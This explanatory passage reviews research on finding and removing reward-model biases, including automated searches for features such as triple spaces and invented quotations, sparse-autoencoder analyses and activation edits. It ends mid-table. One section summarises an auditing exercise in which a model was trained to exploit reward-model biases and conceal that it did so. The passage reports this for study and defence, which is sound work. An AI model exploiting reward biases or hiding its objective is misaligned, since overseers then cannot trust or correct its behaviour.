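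Some features can't be changed without changing something else. When Reber and colleagues asked for a negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes, they got a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". A lower score for that question could reflect its odd wording as much as its tone. The researchers avoided datasets where this happened often, but they had to find such cases by reading the rewrites.

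If a training edit changes two features at once, the reward model may learn to penalise either or both. Suppose GPT-4o makes answers longer whenever it adds jargon, and the edited answer is always the rejected one. The reward model can then fit the labels by penalising jargon, length or both, and it would pass a test on pairs from the same rewriter whichever it penalised. To find out which it had learned, researchers would need some pairs that add jargon at a fixed length and others that add length without jargon.

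## Automated searches for biases nobody has named

A controlled edit can test a feature only after somebody has thought of it. Researchers thought of length, lists and flattery because readers had noticed them in chatbots' answers, but a reward model can also favour things that nobody would think to look for. Jiang and colleagues tested 15 attributes that they had chosen in advance, so they could not find biases towards any others. Christian and colleagues did not have to choose attributes because they scored every possible answer, which is practical only when answers are one token long.

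Newer methods use a language model to read answers along with their scores and suggest features that the reward model might favour. They then test these suggestions by making controlled edits to answers.

### Guess, edit, score and repeat

Wang and colleagues look for features that raise the reward model's score even though an LLM judge tends to reject them.

They search one topic at a time, because a reward model's preferences can depend on what the user wants. The model they studied, Skywork-V2-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. On a broad mix of prompts, it favoured bold text but none of the six other formats they tested. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. The researchers wrote 20 topics by hand, from Python debugging to the meaning of dreams, and had language models write user prompts for each. The search then works as follows:

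1. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and proposes features that might explain the scores. After merging similar proposals, the search keeps 64 candidates.
3. For each candidate, a language model edits some answers to add the feature while changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and the judge chooses between them.
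4. The search drops the weakest candidates, keeps 16, and asks a language model for four variations on each. It then returns to step 3.

After five rounds, the search has tested 320 candidates and keeps the best ten.

In step 2, the researchers reverse the scores, so the answers that the reward model scored highest appear to be the worst. They then ask the language model what the low-scoring answers have in common, which encourages it to name faults. They don't mention reward model biases, because the language model might then list biases described in its training data.

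Step 4 has to balance high reward gain with low approval from the judge. The search favours candidates on or near the Pareto frontier, which is the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. Suppose one feature gains 2.0 and the judge picks it 40% of the time, while a second gains 0.5 and the judge picks it 5% of the time. Neither beats the other on both measures, so both are on the frontier. A third feature that gains 0.4 and is picked 45% of the time is not on the frontier, because the first feature beats it on both.

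Wang and colleagues tested whether repeated rounds help by comparing this five-round search with three-round and one-round versions, each with 320 candidates. The five-round search did best and the one-round search worst. This evidence for repeated rounds is only suggestive, because they ran each version once and only six topics produced any results.

### Ten biases out of 17 candidates

A gain in score might come from one rewriter's habits rather than from the feature. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the final candidates on new prompts, using edits by three models from different developers (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). They then manually removed duplicates and features that people wouldn't mind. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

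The last test used a third set of prompts. To pass, a candidate needed a statistically significant reward gain with at least two of the rewriters and significant disapproval from the judge with at least two. Ten of the 17 passed. The table shows six of them, with the range of results across the three rewriters:

| Topic | Feature added to the answer | Reward gain | How often the judge picked it |
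|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotes a named official without a source | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8–18% |
| The model's consciousness | Claims to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11–12% |
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17–26% |
| Conspiracy theories | Encourages the user to gather evidence | −0.17 to 2.08 | 11–55% |
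| Unethical behaviour | Describes mistakes that get people caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 21–57% |

The last two biases passed, but the evidence for them is weaker than that suggests. With Claude Haiku's edits, the reward model scored the feature higher, but the judge also favored it. With Grok's edits, the judge rated the feature lower, but the reward model did not clearly score it higher. Only GPT-5 mini's edits met both conditions, a higher reward and a lower rating from the judge. The two biases still passed because the rule counted each condition separately. A stricter rule would have left eight biases.

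Wang and colleagues also saved money by using the original answer as the version without the feature. Reber and colleagues warned about this single-rewrite comparison, in which any tidying by the rewriter counts towards the feature's effect. Using three rewriters doesn't help if all three tidy in the same way. However, when GPT-5 mini graded how well the edits left everything else unchanged, it gave the vast majority 9 or 10 out of 10, although some of the edits were its own. Large side effects therefore seem unlikely for most features, but small ones could remain.

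### From typos to triple spaces

The preference for triple spaces is the strangest result, and the researchers didn't expect it. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo, which led the search to propose typos as a candidate. It reached triple spaces three steps later:

| Step | Candidate | Reward gain | How often the judge picked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
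| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalised the first two candidates, so a search that kept only features with positive gains would have discarded them. They presumably survived because the judge rated them so low that few other candidates had both a higher reward and a lower rating from the judge. None of the sampled answers contained triple spaces, so the search could find that feature only by varying an earlier idea.

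The bias varies by topic, which an average over all the topics would mostly hide. When Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, the average score rose in 13 and fell in 7. The largest gains were for conspiracy theories (2.37) and questions about the model's consciousness (2.31). For workplace emails, triple spaces lowered the score by 3.68.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may never learn to exploit the bias. Suppose the starting model writes a triple-spaced answer once in a trillion times. At beta = 0.1, a reward gain of 1.27 would multiply that answer's relative probability by about 330,000, to roughly one in three million. Because the starting model so rarely writes this way, the policy is unlikely to exploit the bias unless another change in training makes odd spacing more common.

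### Invented details

That protection is much weaker for false information, which language models already produce. The search found that Skywork-V2-8B rewards an unsourced quotation from a named official in answers to questions about events that never happened. In one example, the original answer declined to give information about a newspaper's publication history. The edited version added that the newspaper's editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", had said, "That's false."

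Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation was one case of a broader pattern. They hand-wrote a new attribute asking for specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge picked the version with them only 15.6% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 2.52 corresponds to preferring the false version about 93% of the time.

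A candidate can therefore pass every statistical test and still describe the bias poorly. A developer who retrained the model to ignore unsourced quotations might not remove its preference for other invented details. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend that a person read the surviving candidates and the edited answers.

### What the search can miss

The search found no candidates for thirteen topics, which might mean that the reward model has no biases there or that the search missed them. To estimate how much the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted preferences for section headers, lists, and openings such as "Sure" in an ordinary reward model. They used the same model as both the reward model and the judge, adding a bonus to the reward model's score for every answer that had the feature and subtracting the same amount from the judge's score. They also added random noise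 to both scores to represent other possible influences.

The language model in step 2 often proposed the planted feature even when the noise far outweighed the bonus. If the scores are mostly noise, it is probably proposing features because they stand out in the text, as all three planted features do, so a subtler feature might need a much clearer signal.

The language model was much more likely to propose a feature when a good share of the answers had it and a good share didn't. The estimates are rough because each condition had only ten trials. The test covered only step 2, so it doesn't measure how many rare features the later rounds would recover.

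Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive bias, though other biases likely remain. This seems reasonable for Skywork-V2-8B on their synthetic prompts. They didn't test other families of reward models, mainly because of the cost of the judge, and real users may ask questions that differ from the synthetic prompts.

### Training a model to explain the scores

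RewardExplainer, by He and colleagues, uses controlled edits to train a language model to explain a particular reward model's scores. The language model takes two answers, with a label showing which one scored higher, and lists the differences that might be responsible.

Training has two stages. A small open model first learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs. It then proposes several explanations for each of about 4,000 pairs, and another language model tests each one. An explanation passes only if adding the feature it describes to the lower-scoring answer raises that answer's score, and removing the feature from the higher-scoring answer lowers that answer's score. Explanations that pass become the preferred examples for DPO, and the rest become the rejected ones.

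For one pair of answers to the question "Why can cattle fly?", the proposed explanation was that the reward model favours answers that address the question directly before adding context. Putting "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of the lower-scoring answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. In the other answer, moving the direct statement to the end of a background sentence lowered the score from 7.06 to 5.75. The first edit also made a confused answer clearer about the facts, so improved accuracy may explain some of its larger effect.

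The table shows results for one reward model, FsfairX, on 300 new pairs. The last column gives how often an LLM judge could tell from an explanation alone which answer the reward model had preferred:

| Source of the explanations | Passed both edits | Preferred answer identified |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' fixed attributes | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| RewardExplainer before DPO | 32.3% | 73.6% |
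| RewardExplainer after DPO | 48.4% | 91.6% |

Feedback from the edits clearly helped, and a 4-billion-parameter explainer ended up performing much better than GPT-4o. But more than half of its explanations still failed at least one edit, even though any change in the right direction, however small, counted as a success. The gap between the two columns matters because an explanation can identify the preferred answer by naming a feature that merely accompanies a high score, and only the edits can show whether that feature affects the score.

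Most explanations don't describe biases. A reward model that favours direct answers or clear steps is doing its job. To find the biases of another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues took 50 pairs and kept an explanation only if it passed both edits and the reward model had disagreed with people about the pair. They then had GPT-5.5 group and filter the results, which left six:

- padding that adds little
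- polished or prestigious language
- repeating the user's own context back to them
- broadening the answer beyond the question
- more assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty that make an answer seem credible

Most of these closely resemble biases researchers had already named, such as biases toward length, jargon and confident wording. They are less surprising than the triple-space bias but probably matter more, because these features are very common in policy outputs.

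He and colleagues then retrained the reward models on pairs in which the rejected answer had one of these features, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary preference data. RM-Mistral-7B's score on RewardHackBench rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. A control trained on the same total amount of data, all of it ordinary, reached 76.2%, so most of that gain didn't require the bias-specific pairs. Those pairs made more difference on JudgeBiasBench, where the score rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for the control.

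Training against the sixth feature is risky. In He and colleagues' example, an answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" without support, which a reward model shouldn't reward. But if numerical uncertainty appears only in rejected answers, the model may learn to penalise well-founded uncertainty too, adding to the existing penalty on hedging.

### Searching the preference data

Developers can also search the preference data before training a reward model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) does this with sparse autoencoders, which turn the numbers inside a neural network into features people can interpret.

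The method starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes to represent a text. A single number in the list usually has no clear meaning, because each one mixes many properties of the text. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which converts the embedding into a much longer list of features, and a decoder, which reconstructs the embedding from those features. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) gives the usual formula for the encoder:

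features = ReLU(W × embedding + b)

W and b are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately while keeping most features at zero, so it represents each text with a few features from a large set. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable.

As an invented example, suppose an embedding has only two numbers, (0.9, 0.1), and there are three features. The first feature uses the first number, the second uses the second number, and the third uses the negative of the first. Adding b = −0.2 to each gives 0.7, −0.1 and −1.1. ReLU then changes the negative results to 0, so only the first feature is active. If the texts that activate it most strongly are nearly all refusals, a researcher or a language model can label it "refuses the request".

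The same technique works on a reward model's internal activations. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Riggs and Brinkmann trained six autoencoders on different layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model to look for features that affect its score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an autoencoder into the reward model and uses GPT-4o to label the features. One feature responds to calculation and programming, and another to privacy and respectful communication. Wang and colleagues also tried using autoencoders to find undesirable features that raise the reward, but their first experiments were less fruitful than the search with edits.

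Movva and colleagues apply the autoencoder to embeddings of the answers in a preference dataset, then select the features that best predict which answer people chose. Sharma and colleagues used a similar regression earlier to study sycophancy, but they had to specify their 23 features in advance.

The method separates what a dataset can measure from what its annotators prefer. If the two answers in every pair are equally formal, the labels contain no information about whether the annotators prefer formality. A reward model trained on those labels will still score formal and informal answers, but those scores must come from its base network or from other features.

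*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, found that 5–10 concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in six datasets. One concept was "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers". The later version covers seven datasets and reaches a similar conclusion.

Some of the preferences were potentially unsafe. Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. A reward model trained on the original votes would have correctly learned what the voters wanted, and the developer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

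*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), by Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, summarises preferences in plain sentences. A language model reads preference pairs and proposes principles that would explain the choices, such as "prefer the answer that gives more detail". The method merges similar principles, checks how often each one agrees with the labels, and keeps those that agree best. To test the final list, the researchers give it to a language model and check how well the model reproduces the original choices. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), also led by Findeis, extends this approach to compare the personality traits that different datasets encourage and different language models display.

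All these data searches rest on correlations, so they can't show whether people preferred headers themselves or something that appeared alongside them. They also can't detect errors that arise when the reward model is trained, such as the exaggerated penalty on hedging that Zhou and colleagues found.

### Searching for answers with the wrong score

Another approach looks for individual answers that a reward model badly misjudges. Adv-RM, introduced in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write poor answers that score highly, then adds those answers to the reward model's training data as rejected examples. REFORM, described in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), uses the reward model's own scores to generate answers that the model misjudges, and also retrains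 it on them.

These methods can find answers that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. But Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to turn such examples into a description of a general bias. Suppose an answer that repeats its first sentence, switches into French and ends with a row of asterisks gets an extremely high score. Any one of these oddities, or all three together, might be responsible. If retraining lowers the answer's score, the reward model may have learned to penalise French.

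To find the cause, a researcher could write a normal version of the answer, add the oddities one at a time, and repeat the test on other prompts. Failures found by Adv-RM or REFORM could also serve as the first candidates in a search like the one by Wang and colleagues, which depends heavily on what its sampled answers contain. The adversarial methods could find failures that those samples miss, and the search could then check whether they are general.

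### Working backwards from the policy

Sometimes a policy's odd behaviour is the first sign of a bias. In a 2025 auditing exercise, Anthropic tested whether people could work backwards from such behaviour to its cause. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a public version of the exercise's model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

Researchers trained a language model on synthetic documents claiming that reward models have certain biases. They then trained it to exploit some of those biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them worked it out. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data.

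The researchers had planted the biases, so they knew the right answer, which is rarely true in a real audit. The exercise is only indirect evidence about auditing reward models, because the teams examined a policy with a deliberately trained objective, and an accidental bias may leave fewer traces in the training data.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental bias that reached a released product. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in its answers asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming, but references to the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4.

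The next investigation found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, making them about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with answers to the same task that didn't. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to score answers with these words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

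OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy personality, but mentions of creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. Some of the model's answers also went into later fine-tuning data, where the company found many more mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal, and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training by then and showed the same habit, so the company added an instruction against it to the model's Codex prompt.

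The comparison within tasks is stronger evidence than a pooled correlation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin". Answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful overall, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same sentence would show how much the word itself affected the reward. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the signal came from a reward model trained on people's choices or from another kind of grader.

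### When the judge shares the bias

The test that Wang and colleagues use would probably have missed the goblins. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming, so a judge comparing two versions of one answer might well prefer the one with the goblin. The goblins became a problem because they recurred across many answers, and pairwise comparisons don't measure how often a feature recurs. To catch this, an auditor would have to show the judge many answers at once, or count how often a feature appears before and after training.

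The search will also miss features that the judge overvalues. It discards any candidate that the judge picks more than half the time, so it can find only disagreements between the reward model and the judge. With judges like those Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, it would probably drop flattery in the first few rounds.

The reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, gave a significant bonus to responses telling believers in conspiracy theories that their vigilance shows responsible scepticism. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge in this search, disfavoured that flattery. But the search found no similar bias towards flattering users who hold a subtle misconception or want a critique of their own writing. Either the reward model doesn't favour flattery in those cases, or the judge favours it too, or the search never proposed the right feature. The results can't distinguish these explanations. Shared preferences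 are quite possible, since Skywork's developers used AI as well as people to curate the reward model's preference data.

A judge can also make a reasonable preference look like a bias. One answer to a question about chemtrails reads, in full, "I can't help with that." The edited version adds that a user in distress could consider speaking to a mental health professional. The judge usually preferred answers without such additions, perhaps because they are patronising when the user hasn't mentioned distress. Other readers might think the bare refusal is worse. Wang and colleagues checked the final candidates by hand, but a larger and more varied group of people might disagree with some of their decisions.

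He and colleagues rely less on a judge at this point because they look for biases only where the reward model disagreed with human labels. Annotators' mistakes can then affect the search again. If annotators also preferred the padded answer, the search leaves out that pair.

Wang and colleagues note that their method works for any two models, even when neither is better than the other. Running it with judges from several developers would show which results depend on the judge, but it wouldn't expose a preference that all the judges share. To find one, auditors would need people to vote on some of the candidates that the search discarded. Wang and colleagues reviewed only the surviving candidates, which can remove false alarms but can't recover a bias that the judge favored.

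## Finding and removing biases in a model's internal activations

A developer can also intervene in the calculation that turns an answer into a score. This approach falls between retraining on edited pairs, which changes the whole reward model, and calibration, which changes only the finished score.

As a reward model reads an answer, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The last layer usually computes the score as a weighted sum of the final activations:

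score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of final activations, w is an equally long list of learned weights, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The methods below mostly rely on the idea that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space. For example, if hedging an answer always shifts h in roughly the same direction, a developer can measure that shift and remove its effect on the score.

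### A penalty for sycophancy

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used this idea to make a reward model less favourable to flattery. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, on four sets of answers labelled as sycophantic or not. The probe's output, S, is positive for sycophantic answers and negative for others, and they subtracted it from the reward:

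adjusted reward = r − λ × S

Suppose a flattering comment on a poem has a reward of 2.0 and a candid one has 1.7, and the probe scores them 1 and −1. Subtracting λ = 0.3 times the probe score changes the rewards to 1.7 and 2.0, so the candid comment now scores higher. Papadatos and Freedman chose λ so that, among 32 comments on the same poem, the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward.

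The adjusted reward was tested with best-of-N sampling on feedback for 300 poems, using N up to 32. Some prompts said that the user liked the poem and others that the user disliked it. For each type of prompt, GPT-4 judged how often the feedback was more positive than feedback given without a stated opinion. The gap between these two rates measures sycophancy. As N grew, the gap widened under the original reward and narrowed under the adjusted one.

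Papadatos and Freedman left the penalty's effect on general performance for later work, and they warn that probes can be brittle. Poems are also an easy test case, because a user's opinion of a poem isn't simply right or wrong. The test therefore can't show whether the penalty would also discourage agreement with users who are right.

### Subtracting a direction

Fein and colleagues remove a feature from the activations instead of penalising it. They collect the final activations for answers with the feature and for matching answers without it, average each group, and take the difference. Dividing that difference by its length gives a direction, p. They then subtract each activation's component along p:

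p = (average h with the feature − average h without it) / length of that difference

edited h = h − α × (p · h) × p

Setting α to 1 removes the whole component, and a smaller value removes part of it.

An invented reward model with two activations shows the effect. Direct answers have average activations of (2, 1), and hedged answers have (5, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so p is (0.6, 0.8). The model's weights are (1, −1) and b is 0, so its score is the first activation minus the second.

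| Answer | Activations | Score | Component along p | Edited activations | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, direct | (2, 1) | 1.0 | 2.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.4 |
| Correct, hedged | (5, 5) | 0 | 7.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.4 |
| Wrong, direct | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.0 | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.7 |

Before the edit, the reward model scores the hedged correct answer below the wrong one. Afterwards, it scores the hedged and direct correct answers equally, and both above the wrong one. The edit also removes any useful information that lies along p, which matters little if p encodes only hedging.

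When the score is a weighted sum, a developer can get the same result by editing the weights instead of the activations. In this example, changing the weights from (1, −1) to (1.12, −0.84) produces exactly the new scores in the table. The edited reward model takes no more compute to run than the original.

### Length, hedging and position

Fein and colleagues tried the edit on the five reward models from their audit. They computed the length direction from verbose and concise versions of correct maths solutions. The table shows how often each model preferred the verbose correct solution to an incorrect one. The gap is that rate minus the rate for concise correct solutions, so it should ideally be zero.

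| Reward model | Verbose solution preferred | Gap before, in points | Gap after, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% → 46.6% | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% → 75.9% | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% → 81.4% | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% → 75.5% | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% → 69.8% | −7.5 | −5.5 |

The same procedure reduced both DeBERTa's preference for verbosity and the newer models' penalty on it, because removing the component reduces a bias in either direction. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

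The results for hedging were stronger. The average loss of accuracy from hedging the correct answer fell from 22.6 percentage points to almost zero. When the reward models couldn't identify the correct answer, they now preferred its hedged version in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set. They still usually preferred the direct version when they could identify the answer. The models' activations therefore contained some information about which answers were doubtful, which the general penalty on hedging had mostly hidden.

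Removing too much of a direction can destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and removed the directions for these labels from reward models' activations. They then measured the correlation between the confidence a model preferred and whether its chosen answer was correct. Full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half left the Llama model's correlation unchanged. A developer would need answers marked as correct or incorrect to find how much to remove for each model.

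The edit reduced position bias sharply in DeBERTa but unevenly in other models. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across answer positions dropped from 27.7 to 4.3 points, while Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6. When the options appeared in an ordinary sentence, however, the edit reduced Skywork-Llama-8B's gap between the first and last positions from 24.3 to 19.1 points.

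With all the edits combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues showed statistically that accuracy fell by no more than 5 points, but this margin is generous because the top five models on the leaderboard are only about 5 points apart. The largest drop among the newer models was 1.9 points, for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

The edits can also change the scale of the scores. Combining the edits in one of the Skywork models shrank the average score gap between good and bad answers on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 to 5.0. A developer would need to lower beta or rescale the scores to compensate.

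### Why sycophancy and model style resist

For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues computed the direction from answers that agreed or disagreed with a user's suggestion. Removing it often reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but it also removed much of the benefit of correct ones. On one set of reasoning questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. The share of its originally wrong answers that a correct suggestion fixed also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B lost most of the benefit of correct suggestions, and its agreement with wrong ones rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

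The hedging edit worked because a single shift in the activations accounted for most of the unwanted penalty. Excessive agreement is harder to correct this way because agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong. Subtracting a direction that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones affects agreement whether the user is right or wrong. Shapira and colleagues' penalty faces the same difficulty, since someone or something has to recognise the user's mistake.

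There is no single model style to remove, because a reward model may favour text that resembles one language model's writing and penalise text that resembles another's. Fein and colleagues argue that these preferences are also entangled with content and vary with the prompt. Their argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for sycophancy, where they tested the edit directly.

### Switching off formatting features

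A reward model's earlier layers may represent a feature more cleanly than its final layer. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) edits activations in these earlier layers using sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation as a combination of a few interpretable features. Other researchers had already trained the autoencoders on the base language model, Llama 3.1 8B.

GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers with Markdown formatting (the symbols that produce bold text, lists and headings) and a plain version of each with the same words. For every autoencoder feature, the researchers measured how much more active it was in the Markdown version. They favoured features with a large average difference that varied little from pair to pair:

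feature score = average difference / (variance of the difference + a small constant)

SteerRM selects the ten features with the highest scores. When the reward model processes a new answer, SteerRM sets those features to zero, converts the rest back into activations and passes them to the next layer. Most of the highest-scoring candidates were in layers 1–3, and one of them responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

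Sun and colleagues tested the correction on six reward models using RM-Bench. Average accuracy rose by 7.3 points on hard pairs, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. It fell by 5.1 points on easy pairs, in which the correct answer is more elaborate, and by 1.0 point on pairs with matching styles. Some loss on easy pairs is expected, because style had been helping the models choose correctly. The corrected models still got only 44–61% of the hard pairs right. Part of the remaining bias may be related to length, since a third of the hard comparisons pair a short correct answer with a longer wrong one, with no Markdown in either.

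The method also raised a small Gemma-based reward model's accuracy on hard pairs from 39.1% to 44.8%. In a separate test, adding polite phrases to the worse answers lowered one Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

The autoencoder can't reproduce activations exactly, so passing activations through it changes rewards even before any features are removed. The shift was about 0.65 to 1.14 even in the layers where the autoencoder worked best. The errors grew sharply beyond layer 9, so SteerRM edits only the first ten layers and couldn't remove a bias that first appears deeper in the network.

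Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder edit that subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain activations from every answer. In one Skywork model, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, but accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.9% to 20.8%. The edit had apparently made the model prefer plain answers instead of elaborate ones. Across the six models, overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%.

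This experiment doesn't support their general conclusion that effective correction requires sparse features. The cruder edit subtracts the same amount from every answer, whereas Fein and colleagues subtract each answer's own component along the direction. The two edits also act on different layers. Subtracting a constant just before the final weighted sum would lower every score equally and leave the rankings unchanged, so the cruder edit's failure is weak evidence about whether projection works.

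### Choosing edits for a new dataset

SteerRM and projection require the developer to choose a bias to remove. In *BiasReducer*, Liu and colleagues prepare edits for a list of attributes, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use, then select the ones a particular dataset needs.

One method first trains an encoder, similar to a sparse autoencoder, on the differences between the activations of preferred and rejected answers. The encoder reserves a feature for each attribute on a predefined list, whereas an ordinary autoencoder finds its own features. The length feature, for example, is trained on differences in word count so that it tracks length, and on lengthened and shortened rewrites to set which direction means longer.

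Next, they calculate how the reward model's activations vary with each feature, which gives a direction C, and edit the last layer's weights:

new w = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

At λ = 1, this is the projection from the example above, expressed as a change to the weights. Liu and colleagues choose λ separately for each attribute, looking for the value that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount.

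The gains depend heavily on the choice of direction. With the encoder–decoder's own direction for each attribute, the average gains on the three benchmarks were only 0.4 to 0.6 points. A direction can reconstruct a feature well without capturing how the reward depends on that feature.

To select edits for a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes twice, once by how strongly the scores vary with each attribute and once by how much its edit would change the scores, then adds the two ranks. This requires answers and their scores but no preference labels. A sample of 200 answers led to the same choice as the full set in 97% of trials. The main version combines up to four edits.

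Liu and colleagues compared it with the original reward models and with two kinds of further training. One used RRM's method of re-pairing answers with other prompts. The other, intervention fine-tuning, used their controlled rewrites mixed with ordinary preference data. The table gives average accuracy for five reward models, with gains in points:

| Benchmark | Original | RRM-based training | Intervention fine-tuning | BiasReducer |
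|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | +4.2 | +2.0 | +8.3 |
| Arena, style-conflict pairs | 32.8% | +4.8 | +4.2 | +18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | +4.6 | +3.5 | +6.9 |

The average for the Arena pairs depends heavily on RM-Mistral-7B, which improved by 35.8 points. The other four models improved by an average of 13.5 points. On JudgeBiasBench, RRM-based training did better than BiasReducer for two of the five models.

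The first two tests contain only pairs in which style favours the worse answer, so a reward model could also do well on them by developing a bias towards plain answers. The cap on lost accuracy reduces this risk but doesn't rule it out, and results on RM-Bench's easy pairs would help show whether such a bias developed. However, policies trained on one edited model were less verbose and less sycophantic than those trained on the original.

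A policy's answers change during training, so edits selected to suit its early answers may not suit its later ones. A developer could repeat the selection as training proceeds because it needs no labels, but changing the reward partway through might make training less stable.

### Tracing a bias back to its training pairs

The bias in a reward model's activations comes from its training, and *Patterning in Practice* reweights the training data instead of changing the finished model. Wang and colleagues retrain the reward model on the same preference pairs, but give each pair a new weight so that some count for more.

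To choose the weights, they estimate each pair's influence on the bias. They start with a trained reward model and sample many slightly different versions of it that still fit the training data well. For each version, they record the loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's easy, style-matched and hard pairs. If the versions that fit a certain training pair better also tend to do better on the hard pairs, giving that training pair more weight should improve accuracy on the hard pairs. The measure of this relationship is called a susceptibility:

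susceptibility = −covariance(benchmark loss, loss on the training pair − average training loss)

A negative susceptibility means that more weight on the pair should lower the benchmark loss.

The researchers then set a target for the three benchmark losses, such as (2, −1, −2), which means a higher loss on easy pairs, where style had been helping, and a lower loss on the other two groups.

A simplified version of the calculation multiplies each training pair's three susceptibilities by the target values (2, −1 and −2) and adds the results. For example, a pair with susceptibilities of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 scores 2 × (−0.2) + (−1) × 0 + (−2) × 0.2 = −0.8, so it gets less weight. A pair with 0.1, 0 and −0.3 scores +0.8, so it gets more. The full method also corrects for overlap between the three losses. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected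 answers in those pairs.

They trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, using about 74,500 pairs. The table compares the results with SteerRM's, in percentage points. The 15-target version of patterning sets separate targets for chat, code, maths and two kinds of safety question.

| Method | Base model | Easy pairs | Matched styles | Hard pairs | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, 3 targets | Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
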